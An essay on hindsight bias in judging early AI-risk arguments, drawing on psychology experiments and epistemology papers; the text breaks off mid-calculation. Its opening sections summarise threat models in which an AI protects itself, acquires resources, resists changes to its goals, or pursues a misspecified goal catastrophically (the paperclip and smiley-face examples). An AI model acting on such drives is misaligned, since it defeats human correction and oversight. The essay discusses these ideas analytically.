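# Hindsight bias in judging how credible early AI risk arguments were

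## What is being judged, and how knowing the outcome can distort the judgment

In the 2000s a few writers argued that people might build machines smarter than themselves within the century, and that such machines might destroy humanity. The best known were Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AI has since advanced far faster than most experts expected, and some people who used to dismiss the warnings now think they deserved belief all along. But these people are judging the warnings after seeing how AI developed, and psychologists have found that knowing an outcome distorts judgments about the past.

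The question is how much a careful reader in, say, 2008 should have believed the early arguments for catastrophic risk from smarter-than-human AI. "Early" here means published from about 2000 to 2009, before deep learning (the training of large, many-layered neural networks on data) took over the field. A fair answer has to rest only on the evidence of the time, meaning everything a person could have known at that date. The warranted credence is the degree of belief that this evidence supported.

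### Six claims, made at different strengths

The case is a chain of claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others:

1. People could build smarter-than-human AI this century.
2. It could arrive in a fast takeoff, also called FOOM: a jump from roughly human to vastly superhuman AI within hours or weeks, probably inside one project.
3. A system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal (orthogonality).
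4. Systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation (instrumental convergence).
5. Human values are hard to specify well enough to give to a machine.
6. Catastrophe is therefore likely.

The idea behind the first two claims is much older than the 2000s. The statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Good wrongly thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine in the twentieth century. But in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) also expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural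 circuitry", which looks impressive now. An assessment of his foresight should count both predictions.

Writers in the 2000s were more careful about dates. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote only that there was no good reason to assign a negligible probability to superintelligence within the lifetime of some people then alive. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, from the same period, he wrote that picturing the world of 2050 without human-level AI was a big assumption. Both statements are arguments against ruling out a possibility, so a reader who put the chance at 10 percent could have agreed with them.

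Early writers made stronger and weaker versions of the fast takeoff claim. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used it partly as an engineering assumption. He argued that designers of a safe AI should plan for a leap to superintelligence in "weeks or hours", just as bridge builders plan for heavier traffic than anyone expects. But he also thought an extremely rapid takeoff by a single self-improving AI was the most likely course of events. Bostrom presented a fast transition as a possibility, "perhaps a matter of days rather than years". In *What I Think, If Not Why*, written during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky (2008) said his argument would still hold if the takeoff, which he called "FOOM", lasted two years. A two-year takeoff would therefore count against his 2001 forecast but not against his 2008 argument.

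The standard illustration of orthogonality is Bostrom's superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which resists any attempt to change that goal. Yudkowsky (2006) reached a similar conclusion from biology in a draft book chapter. He pictured a map of all possible minds on which humanity fills one tiny circle, so we can learn very little from experience with people about what an arbitrary AI would want. This argument concerns which minds are possible, and it does not establish how often real engineering projects would produce minds far from the human circle.

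*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, gave the decade's fullest statement of instrumental convergence. Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, and guard their goals against modification. A system is better able to pursue almost any goal if it continues to exist, has more resources, and keeps that goal. He wrote that these tendencies would appear "unless explicitly counteracted", but left open how hard it would be to counteract them. The terms "orthogonality" and "instrumental convergence" came into use only after 2009, so a reader in 2008 met both ideas without the labels that now make them sound like established theses.

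Bostrom's worry about specifying values was that a well-meaning team might make a big mistake in designing the goal system. Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), drafted in 2006, examined a proposal to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces and voices and then reward them for producing it. Such a system might behave well while helping people was its only way to get smiles. Once it was powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces, because its training had never distinguished smiling faces from happy people.

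Yudkowsky's earlier treatment of the same difficulty was more hopeful. In 2001 he discussed an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the whole solar system into computing hardware to do so. He had a sceptic tell the story, and replied that everyone who hears it recognises the behaviour as unfriendly. The problem might disappear, he argued, if designers could build an AI that fully understood whatever people use to make that judgment. These differences matter to anyone grading "Yudkowsky's argument", and he gave some guidance on which version to grade. When the later chapter was ready, he announced it as the new standard introduction and asked people to redirect their links from *Creating Friendly AI* to it.

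The remaining claim is the conclusion that catastrophe is likely. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) listed ways in which humanity might come to a sudden end, roughly in order of probability, and placed "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth. He ranked it below the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down. He thought it misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25 percent. That figure covers all such risks together, though people sometimes remember it as a forecast about AI. At the end of 2008, Yudkowsky held the stronger position that an unfriendly AI was the default result of a FOOM and that avoiding it would take extraordinary effort.

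A chain of claims like this can be weaker than it feels. Suppose a reader in 2008 gave each of the first five claims a probability of 80 percent, assuming the ones before it were true. The probability that all five hold is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. At 90 percent each it is 59 percent, and at 50 percent each it is 3 percent. This calculation somewhat understates the probability of the conclusion, since a slow takeoff could also end badly and the second claim is not strictly necessary. Still, two people could find every step reasonable and disagree widely about the conclusion. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic, which statements he denied, Caplan (2016) took the case piece by piece. He agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the statement on orthogonality too full of jargon to be sure whether he agreed.

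Vindication, the later confirmation of a claim, therefore has to be judged one claim at a time. The very capable AI of the 2020s strongly supports the first claim, but how far today's systems support the others is a separate question.

### Four questions that people run together

"They were right" can answer any of four questions: whether the claim was true, what credence the evidence of the time warranted, whether the author was a reliable forecaster, and whether it was wise to act on the claim.

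A weather forecast shows how these differ. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain on Saturday, and it rains. The claim "It will rain on Saturday" was true, but the warranted credence was still 30 percent if Friday's charts supported that figure. The forecaster's reliability depends on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. Over many days with a 30 percent forecast, it should rain on about three in ten. One rainy Saturday is very little evidence about calibration. Now suppose that getting soaked is ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella unnecessarily. Carrying one then makes sense whenever the chance of rain is above 10 percent, so it made sense on Saturday and would have even if the sky had stayed clear.

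A neighbour might have been certain of rain because of an aching knee, and so been both right and more confident than the forecaster. This is lucky foresight, a correct prediction whose stated reasons did not make it likely to be correct. Some present-day critics of the early arguments suspect that the authors similarly foresaw powerful AI for reasons that had little to do with how it came about. The suspicion may be wrong, but the arrival of powerful AI does not refute it.

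Conversely, a claim can turn out to be false and still have deserved some credence when it was made. Bostrom gives the example of the first atomic bomb test. Before the test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a real risk at the time because people could not yet rule it out and had to decide on the knowledge they had.

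An argument can justify action even if it is probably wrong, especially when the stakes are enormous. Bostrom wrote that existential risk would deserve very serious attention even at a probability of about 1 percent. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that, on a strict calculation of lives, a 0.1 percent chance of a superhuman AI should weigh as much as the certainty of an AI running a city's traffic, though he added that he did not follow such calculations strictly. By this reasoning, a reader in 2008 could have thought the early arguments were probably wrong and still wanted somebody to work on them. Many people who now say "we should have listened" may mean only that, which is much easier to defend than "we should have believed it".

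Believing in the danger also didn't commit a writer to a particular policy. Good held that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Bostrom, in the 2003 paper that contains the paperclip example, concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", since it could then protect them from other dangers such as nanotechnology. A person can think that Bostrom described the hazard correctly but gave bad advice, or the reverse.

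### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as having been more predictable after learning that it happened. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) gives the example of a voter who thinks in August 2008 that Barack Obama has a 60 percent chance of winning the presidency. After Obama wins in November, the voter decides that the chance in August was at least 80 percent.

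Roese and Vohs distinguish three levels of hindsight bias, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a computer scientist told her colleagues in 2008 that the chance of human-level AI by 2050 was 10 percent. Today she remembers having said 30 percent, an error Roese and Vohs call memory distortion. She also thinks the outcome was inevitable, given faster computers and growing amounts of data, which is a belief about the world. And she may feel that she personally saw it coming, which is a belief about her own foresight. An old email would correct her memory of the number, but it would do much less to correct the other two beliefs, because nobody keeps a record of how open the future looked.

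Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision, or the person who made it, by the outcome rather than by what was known at the time. It can occur even when people understand the probabilities. A reader's comment on *Hindsight bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes people watching a game of chance who call a bet the right decision if it would have won and the wrong one if it would have lost, although they knew the odds beforehand. Similarly, a donor in 2008 might have thought the early AI risk arguments had a 5 percent chance of being right and given money to study them. People would praise that donor's vision now that AI is powerful, but if AI research had stalled for thirty years, the same gift, made for the same reasons, would have looked like a waste of money on science fiction.

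Yudkowsky's essay shows that he understood hindsight bias well before anyone could apply it to his own early arguments about AI risk. He wrote that a model should be judged by how much probability it assigned to what then happened, and that people misremember this in their own favour unless they write their predictions down. He also pointed out that to prevent the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal had stiffened in the cold, engineers would have had to attend to every warning that looked equally serious beforehand. Likewise, anyone who blames readers in 2008 for ignoring AI risk should explain what those readers ought to have done about the other dangers on Bostrom's list, several of which he had ranked higher.

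It is still reasonable to learn from events. Roese and Vohs distinguish learning from hindsight bias by what the new knowledge is used for. A doctor who sees a tumour on a recent X-ray should use that image to treat the patient, but should not conclude from it that an earlier doctor should have seen the tumour on an older image that looked clear. Similarly, a person can reasonably become much more worried about AI because of what AI systems now do, and still be mistaken in thinking that a sensible reader in 2008 should have been equally worried.

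### Why AI risk is harder than the textbook case

In the textbook case of hindsight bias, the outcome is settled. Obama won, and people only have to estimate how likely that looked in August. The early AI risk arguments have only a partial outcome, because highly capable AI exists but the predicted catastrophe has neither happened nor been ruled out. This complicates retrospective grading, the scoring of old forecasts against what has happened since, because graders may judge the whole argument by the part of the outcome they can see. A grader impressed by AI progress may mark every step of the argument as correct. Another may mark the argument as refuted because AI is everywhere and everyone is still alive, even though the catastrophe was supposed to come from systems far beyond human ability, not from whatever AI came first.

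The evidence from the time is also unusually thin. Yudkowsky wrote in his 2006 draft that he could find no major existing works on the subject to cite, and that AI had no equivalent of the statistics astronomers use to estimate the chance of an asteroid strike. Polls taken before an election show how likely each result seemed then. Superintelligence has no comparable record, so a hindsight-free estimate is hard to construct even for someone who can set aside what happened later.

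Human graders will always find that the forecast of extinction from AI has not come true yet, because if it had, nobody would be left to grade it. Bostrom argued more generally in 2002 that people should be careful about treating their survival so far as a sign that they were safe, because only survivors can look back.

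## What experiments show about judging the past after learning the outcome

Measuring hindsight bias requires comparing people who know how something turned out with similar people who do not. Nobody can now recruit the second group for the early AI risk arguments, because anyone able to follow the arguments also knows roughly what AI can do today. Psychologists have made this comparison for wars, state visits, research results and a pandemic. Their experiments give some idea of how much knowing the outcome is likely to shift a judgment about 2008.

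### Supplying the ending

The research began with Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). In the first experiment, 367 students at two Israeli universities read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know: a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta, and two cases from psychotherapy. They then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened. The outcome was different for each group, so three of the four endings were false.

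Students who read an account of the Gurkha war without an ending gave a British victory a probability of 34 percent on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Reading that the Gurkhas had won likewise raised the estimate for that outcome from 21 to 38 percent. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, the estimate was higher among students who had read the ending, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Only about 2 percent of the students thought the reported outcome had been certain. The typical distortion was therefore modest. People still thought events could have gone differently, but considered this less likely than they would have without the ending.

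Fischhoff also asked students to rate the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who weren't told the outcome rated it 4.3, those told that the British won rated it 5.8, and those told that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.1. Knowing the outcome can also change which remarks seem important to anyone who rereads old writing about AI. Good's remark about artificial neural circuitry stands out today because neural networks succeeded, but a reader in 2008 had much less reason to think it important.

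Asking people to set the ending aside did not help much. Fischhoff told 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened, and their estimates still rose by 9.2 points on average. In a third experiment, he asked 94 students to guess how students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Neither figure differs significantly from the original 10.8. Judging what a sensible reader in 2008 would have made of the early AI risk arguments is much the same task as the one in the third experiment.

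Fischhoff acknowledged that some of the increase could in principle be legitimate learning from the outcome. But in the later two experiments, people did not notice the change in their own judgments, or could not undo it.

### Recalling one's own forecast

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. The students made their estimates just before the trip, or in some cases three months before, and were not told that they would be asked about them again. Between two weeks and several months after the trip, the researchers asked them to reproduce their original numbers, and then to say which events they thought had happened. Of the 116 students who took part in both rounds, about two-thirds made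 errors that mostly shifted their remembered estimates toward the outcome.

The bias was much clearer for events that had happened than for events that had not. About three-quarters of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred. Only 57 percent remembered giving lower probabilities than they had to events they believed had not occurred, which is not reliably different from chance. In one class of 41, about 60 percent erred the other way on these non-events, remembering higher probabilities than they had given. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that people pay less attention to non-events. They also suggested that these trips were notable for how little came of them, so students may have remembered being surprised.

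This difference could matter for AI, because very capable systems have arrived and a catastrophe has not. If the pattern carries over, AI progress will distort people's memories of what they believed in 2008 more than the absence of a catastrophe does. One pair of state visits is weak evidence for that, but it is a reason not to assume that the two distortions cancel out.

Hindsight bias was more common among students who had waited longer. For events they believed had happened, 67 percent of those who answered within about two weeks of their forecast showed the bias, compared with 84 percent of those who answered three months or more afterwards. People who now recall their view of AI risk in 2008 are looking back eighteen years, and few of them wrote down a probability at the time.

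The students also forgot how often they had been wrong. By their own account of the news, 10 percent of the events they had given no chance went on to happen. When they later recalled their probabilities, they remembered almost no such surprises. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that this would hinder learning, because a forecaster who forgets being surprised has no reason to forecast differently next time.

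The researchers also asked another 64 people, who had made no forecast before the trips, what they would have predicted. Most of them showed the same tendency when their answers were compared with the typical forecasts of people who had answered beforehand. People can therefore misjudge how things looked at the time even if they had no earlier opinion to misremember.

### Research results and medical decisions

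The early AI risk arguments were mainly about what would happen if people built a certain kind of system. Judging them resembles judging whether a scientist could have predicted the result of an experiment, so the closest laboratory study is probably *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977). Participants read how some experiments were set up. One group then learned the results, while another considered the same results as possibilities. The people who knew the results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to recur if the experiment were repeated. The difference shrank but did not disappear when people also had to explain how the opposite result could have happened.

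A later, similar study found little hindsight bias. In *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) gave descriptions of four psychological studies to 112 online workers and then to 166 psychology students. Some read no results, some read the results, and some read the results with an explanation. Among the online workers, knowing the result clearly reduced surprise for only one of the four studies, on television and language delay, and made no reliable difference to whether they expected a repeat to succeed. Among the students, only one of eight comparisons showed a reliable difference. Everyone had to explain an alternative result before giving any ratings, and Munnich and colleagues suspect that this removed the bias. The experiments also used only four short descriptions and small groups, so they could have missed an effect of ordinary size.

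Experiments on outcome bias ask people to evaluate a decision instead of a probability. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published the classic ones in 1988. In one of their cases, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but that kills 8 percent of patients. The operation succeeds in some versions of the story, and the patient dies in others. Participants knew that the physician had the same information either way, but they still rated the physician's thinking as better when the patient lived. Participants who were asked whether outcomes should count in such an evaluation said that they should not.

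Similarly, a person might correctly estimate that powerful AI looked unlikely in 2008 and still conclude from its arrival that Bostrom or Yudkowsky must have reasoned well.

### How large the effect is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39. This number, usually written d, is the difference between the average answers of people who know the outcome and people who don't, divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65 percent of those who don't. A 1991 meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.17, which converts to a d of about 0.35, and concluded that the effect is small, though sometimes large enough to change decisions.

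Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a d of 0.60. It also repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's work on research results with 608 people and found a d of 0.40. The psychologist Gilad Feldman's group, which ran both studies, went on to replicate Baron and Hershey's medical experiment in 2023. But *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo, 2025), which fixed its methods publicly in advance, ran Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. Pooling all its comparisons gave a d of only 0.12. A smaller project in 2024 also failed to find the effect. These results don't justify discarding the 95 earlier studies, but a grader would be wrong to simply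 subtract Fischhoff's 10.8 points as if they were a constant.

Even the larger estimates of hindsight bias are too small to explain some shifts in judgment. Fischhoff calculated that reporting an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and that the largest increase was a factor of 3.5. If the evidence in 2008 supported a 5 percent chance of smarter-than-human AI this century, or odds of 1 to 19, doubling the odds raises the estimate to just under 10 percent, and multiplying them by 3.5 raises it to about 16 percent. Someone who now says that a reader in 2008 should have been 90 percent sure is far above both figures. Either the evidence in 2008 supported a probability higher than 5 percent, or the person is counting later discoveries as if they had been available then, or hindsight bias can be far larger outside the laboratory. The experiments don't show which explanation is correct,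 but they do give reason not to dismiss every favourable verdict on the early arguments as hindsight bias.

### Which kind of hindsight bias applies to whom

Roese and Vohs distinguish three levels of hindsight bias: memory, inevitability and foreseeability. These do not apply equally to everyone who judges the early arguments. A computer scientist who had a view of AI risk in 2008 is exposed to all three. Someone who was at primary school then, or who never came across the subject, has no earlier opinion to misremember. They can still see the rise of AI as inevitable, and can easily believe that they would have foreseen it and that any sensible reader should have.

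Roese and Vohs attribute the sense that an outcome was inevitable mainly to explanation. The better the story connecting the outcome to earlier events, the larger the bias. There is now a very good story about AI, in which faster chips and more data made neural networks steadily more capable, and newcomers often learn it before they read anything from the 2000s. Wong tested the effect of explanations directly in a 1995 experiment described by Munnich and colleagues. People read descriptions of twelve studies of teaching methods, with either the real result or its opposite, and found a result more obvious when it came with an explanation.

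Hindsight bias can also appear at one of the three levels and not the others when an event is frightening and still going on. Giroux, Derksen and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19*, asked Canadians and Americans in the summer of 2020 to predict case and death counts in six countries. About two months later, they gave them the actual counts and asked them to recall their predictions. The 175 participants remembered their predictions as closer to the truth than they had been. In a second experiment, with 754 people, those who had learned the counts made the same kind of error when estimating what an uninformed person would have predicted two months earlier. Yet people generally rated the pandemic as unforeseeable and avoidable, and those ratings hardly changed between the two dates.

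The stable ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because Giroux and colleagues collected the first set after the pandemic had begun. Even so, a person can sincerely say that nobody could have seen something coming, yet overstate how much people expected it when asked for numbers. Someone who says that AI progress "took everyone by surprise" may therefore give too high a figure for what a reader in 2008 should have believed.

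### Experts and surprising outcomes

It is unclear whether expertise protects people from hindsight bias, so AI researchers may be as prone to it as anyone else when they judge the early arguments. Roese and Vohs report that the 1991 meta-analysis found less bias among experts, while Guilbault and colleagues, who used more studies and a stricter definition of an expert, found no relation between expertise and bias. Expertise could plausibly offer some protection, because experts may remember their earlier judgments better and have less need to reconstruct them. But some experiments have found more bias among people who consider themselves knowledgeable about a subject, perhaps because an answer they have just been given feels like something they already knew.

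Experts also have more related knowledge to set aside when they judge the past. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) set out to test a finding that some of the same researchers had published in 2023. In the earlier work, people's memories of their own estimates moved towards the truth even when they had learned only the values of other items of the same kind. To take an invented example, someone who guesses the population of Lyon and then learns the populations of Marseille and Toulouse may later remember a better guess about Lyon. People in the earlier work also became better at estimating new items, so the bias accompanied real learning. An AI researcher has spent years learning things related to the early arguments, such as how language models behave after training, and hiding the main outcome from that researcher would not remove this knowledge.

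Surprise has mixed effects on hindsight bias. In Fischhoff's first experiment, the less likely an outcome seemed to people who didn't know the ending, the more learning the ending multiplied the odds people gave it. But Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias: On Being Wise After the Event*, describe later findings on surprise as complex and inconsistent. According to Roese and Vohs, a surprising outcome increases the bias only if people find an explanation that makes sense of it. The success of deep learning surprised most experts and now has a widely accepted explanation, so it seems that hindsight bias about it should be strong. People who still find that success baffling should be less prone to the bias, and some may underrate how much a careful reader could have known beforehand.

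Motives also affect hindsight bias. People who could have prevented a failure tend to say afterward that they could not have seen it coming, which spares them the blame, while bystanders tend to say that they knew it would happen. Roese and Vohs cite Israeli supporters of Benjamin Netanyahu, who showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did after he lost the 1999 election. By this reasoning, an AI researcher who dismissed the risk in 2008 has a motive to say that the arguments were unconvincing at the time, and a commentator who had no responsibility has a motive to say that they were obviously strong. An early believer gains self-esteem if the arguments look strong. Even if these people are sincere, that is only weak evidence that they are right.

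### How far the results carry over

Most of these experiments differ from the AI case in ways that affect the size of the bias. The students had no stake in the Gurkha war, whereas people have reputations and fears tied to AI. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones, and larger effects for almanac questions (such as the height of a building) than for real events or case histories. Both findings suggest that the laboratory average may overstate the bias about AI. The long delay since 2008 suggests that the average may understate it, at least for people's memories of their own views. Nobody has measured how these influences combine over eighteen years.

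Judging the early AI risk arguments also differs from the task Fischhoff gave his students, who all read the same 150 words containing all the evidence. People who judge the AI arguments must first decide which books, papers and objections a reader in 2008 ought to have known, and hindsight can distort that choice before they estimate any probability.

A more basic difference is that the students learned a definite ending, whereas the outcome of the early AI risk arguments is only partly known so far. The experiments are therefore most relevant to how foreseeable very capable AI was, and much less relevant to orthogonality, fast takeoff or the likelihood of catastrophe. None of them tested whether people find the remaining steps of an argument stronger after one step turns out to be right.

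## When the outcome is fair evidence about the strength of an old argument

One way to guard against hindsight bias is to ignore the outcome altogether. *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* (2020) argues that anyone evaluating a decision has to leave out the outcome, because it comes after the decision. A lottery winner, for example, was lucky and deserves no credit for foresight. Under the same rule, anyone asking what a reader in 2008 should have believed about AI would have to disregard everything AI has done since.

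Some philosophers reject the rule and argue that learning an outcome should often raise our opinion of the evidence that pointed to it. If they are right, part of the recent change in opinion about the early AI risk arguments is justified, but it is hard to say how large a part.

### Why the outcome can be a clue

Brian Hedden, a philosopher now at MIT, argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019) that learning whether a claim came true can rationally change your estimate of how strongly the earlier evidence supported it. He still called this shift "perfectly rational" when interviewed for *Using reason, again and again* (Dizikes, 2026). He grants that evidence is sometimes misleading, and that the truth of a claim doesn't change how strong the earlier evidence was. But people are usually unsure how strong it was, and the outcome gives them a clue.

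Hedden's definition of hindsight bias uses three quantities. H is a claim, S is the degree (from 0 to 1) to which the evidence of the time supported H, and P stands for the judge's own degrees of belief. The judge shows hindsight bias if, for some threshold t,

P(S > t | H) > P(S > t)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the judge is more confident that the evidence strongly supported the claim on the assumption that the claim is true than without that assumption. Hedden also gives a version in averages, E(S | H) > E(S), where E is the average of the possible values of S, weighted by how probable the judge thinks each one is. He argues that a rational judge will often satisfy both inequalities.

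One reason is that judges rarely have all the evidence that was available beforehand. Hedden gives the example of a juror who must decide how likely a train derailment looked before it happened. The juror reads a briefing, but a long-time railroad employee will have seen many things that no briefing conveys. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so a derailment suggests that the staff had further signs of danger. Similarly, nobody today has read everything that was available about AI in 2008, and AI's later success suggests that some of the unread material was encouraging about its prospects. This inference is only a stopgap, because a judge who reads the journals of the time has less to guess at.

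Hedden's other reason applies even to a judge who has all the evidence, because people can misjudge what evidence supports. Suppose you have raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer, but have half forgotten the formula for analysing them. You remember two versions, which you think are equally likely to be right. One gives a 0.999 probability of cancer after exposure, and the other gives 0.001, so you are 50 percent confident that a given exposed person will get the cancer. Then you learn that this person did get it. The data have not changed, but your confidence that the first version is right should rise from 50 to 99.9 percent.

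Someone judging the early AI risk arguments is in a similar position. Most of the texts survive, and the harder task is to say how much a chain of abstract reasoning supports its conclusion.

If one thing is evidence for another, the second is also evidence for the first. Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, illustrate this with a coin that might be biased towards heads. Learning that it is biased would make you more confident that the next toss will land heads, so seeing it land heads should make you more confident that it is biased. In the same way, learning that your evidence strongly supports a claim should make you more confident in the claim, so learning that the claim is true should make you more confident that your evidence strongly supported it. The argument assumes that people can reasonably be unsure what their evidence supports, and that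 what evidence supports is correlated with the truth. A few philosophers, whom Hedden and Dorst call extreme "level-splitters", would reject the second assumption. They hold that your opinion about what the evidence supports usually doesn't affect how confident you should be in the claim.

Hedden doubts another objection, which is that a perfect reasoner would see exactly how strongly any evidence supports any claim, and so would learn nothing about this from the outcome. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would be able to settle questions of logic, but perhaps not how much weight to give a simple theory against one that fits the data better. Hedden also borrows the philosopher David Christensen's example of a flawless reasoner who proves a theorem and then hears that her coffee contained a drug that causes unnoticed logical slips in 99 percent of people. Her proof is correct, but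 she shouldn't be certain of it. And even if perfect reasoners had no use for hindsight, real judges make mistakes and have to allow for them.

### Dorst's condition

Kevin Dorst, Hedden's co-author, later worked out exactly when the upward shift is rational. In *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* (Dorst, 2024), he asks readers to guess how confident his brother is that Dorst likes broccoli. A reader who guesses 60 percent and then learns that Dorst does like broccoli should raise the guess, perhaps to 80 or 90 percent, because there was a good chance that the brother knew. Dorst argues that the same applies to your own earlier opinions if you are unsure exactly what they were.

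Let e be the event, X the earlier credence in it, and 1e a number that equals 1 if e happens and 0 if it doesn't. Dorst's result is that

E(X | e) > E(X) if and only if Cov(X, 1e) > 0

The covariance, Cov, is positive when X tends to be higher in cases where e is true. The proof takes only a few steps. By definition, the covariance is E(X × 1e) − E(X) × P(e). The product X × 1e is zero whenever e is false, so its average is P(e) × E(X | e). Putting this into the definition gives

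Cov(X, 1e) = P(e) × [E(X | e) − E(X)]

The bracketed term is the hindsight shift. It equals the covariance divided by P(e), and because P(e) is positive, it has the same sign as the covariance. So you should revise upward exactly when you think your earlier credence was positively correlated with the truth.

Some commenters on Dorst's post were not persuaded. One argued that someone who gave a forecast in 2022 for the next US presidential election should answer "What did you predict?" with that forecast, and that revising it upwards afterwards overrates the forecaster. Another denied that people have a hidden "real" opinion behind the number they state, and said that learning the answers to an exam doesn't entitle anyone to claim they knew them while taking it. Dorst replied that it is a "radical idealization" to assume that people know exactly what they thought. In his view, a stated number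 is only an estimate of the person's opinion.

The commenters are right about recorded numbers. But no record shows how strongly the evidence available in 2008 supported a claim about AI, and the outcome can still help us judge that.

### Whether psychologists had overlooked this

Hedden suggests that psychologists have mistaken sound reasoning for an error. In *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, Gerken (2024) replies that they mostly have not. He restates Hedden's main insights as two principles and argues that researchers often recognise them, use them in their explanations and design their studies around them. He concludes that there is ample evidence of real hindsight and outcome bias.

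The older papers give him some support. Fischhoff described his contribution as devising tasks that clearly distinguished the bias from the genuine learning that can come with knowing what happened. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, wrote that showing that people take outcomes into account doesn't establish a bias, because an outcome can be evidence of what the decision-maker knew. They therefore gave participants everything the decision-maker knew, including the probabilities, so the patient's death in the heart surgery case added no information about the risk.

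However, it is easier to give people all the evidence than to tell them how strong it is. Fischhoff's students all read the same 150-word passage, but nobody told them how strongly it supported a British victory over the Gurkhas. By Hedden's reasoning, a student who read that the British had won could sensibly conclude that the passage favoured the British more than it seemed to. False endings misled other students in the same way, but those students were not necessarily irrational.

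Kneer and Skoczeń (2022), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, tested whether the shift is a mistake by people's own standards. They wrote a story about a strawberry farmer who houses her workers near a river and decides against flood protection one year. In one version nothing happens, and in the other a sudden flood kills a worker and his two children. Among 169 people who each read one version, those who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely and blamed the farmer more. The researchers then showed both versions side by side to another 84 people, and about 80 percent of them gave the two farmers the same probability of a flood, to within five points on a 100-point scale. Kneer and Skoczeń infer that most people don't think an outcome should affect such a probability, and that the difference between the separate groups was therefore an error.

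This counts against the idea that people mean something different by "probability" after the event, but it is weaker evidence against Hedden. The two farmers had the same evidence, so it supported the same probability for both, and a rational judge who sees both stories will give both the same number. It doesn't follow that someone who hears only about the flood should give the same number as someone who hears only about the dry year.

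Mistaken memories are better evidence that people overshoot. If people forget the probabilities they gave and sensibly reconstruct them from what happened, then over many events that did happen, their reconstructions should average out to the numbers they gave. In Fischhoff and Beyth's study of Nixon's trips, most students remembered giving such events higher probabilities than they had. The researchers had asked for the original numbers, which weakens a reply Dorst could make, that the students were reporting what they had really thought rather than what they had written down. The simpler explanation is that they relied too much on the outcome.

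Hedden and Dorst can accept this. Hedden says that people may shift too far, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem, and Dorst doesn't defend the size of the shifts people actually make. Hughes, in *Evidence and Bias*, likewise notes that even if Hedden's arguments succeed, people may systematically overestimate what an outcome shows. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much of the measured shift is excessive, and so whether "bias" is the right word by default. To settle that for a particular case, we need some idea of how large a shift would be justified.

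### How large a justified shift would be

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A judge wants to know how far the evidence of 2008 supported the claim that people could build smarter-than-human AI this century. She isn't sure how to weigh it. She thinks it may have supported the claim to 2 percent, 10 percent or 40 percent, and gives these possibilities weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Before taking the outcome into account, her estimate is

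0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%

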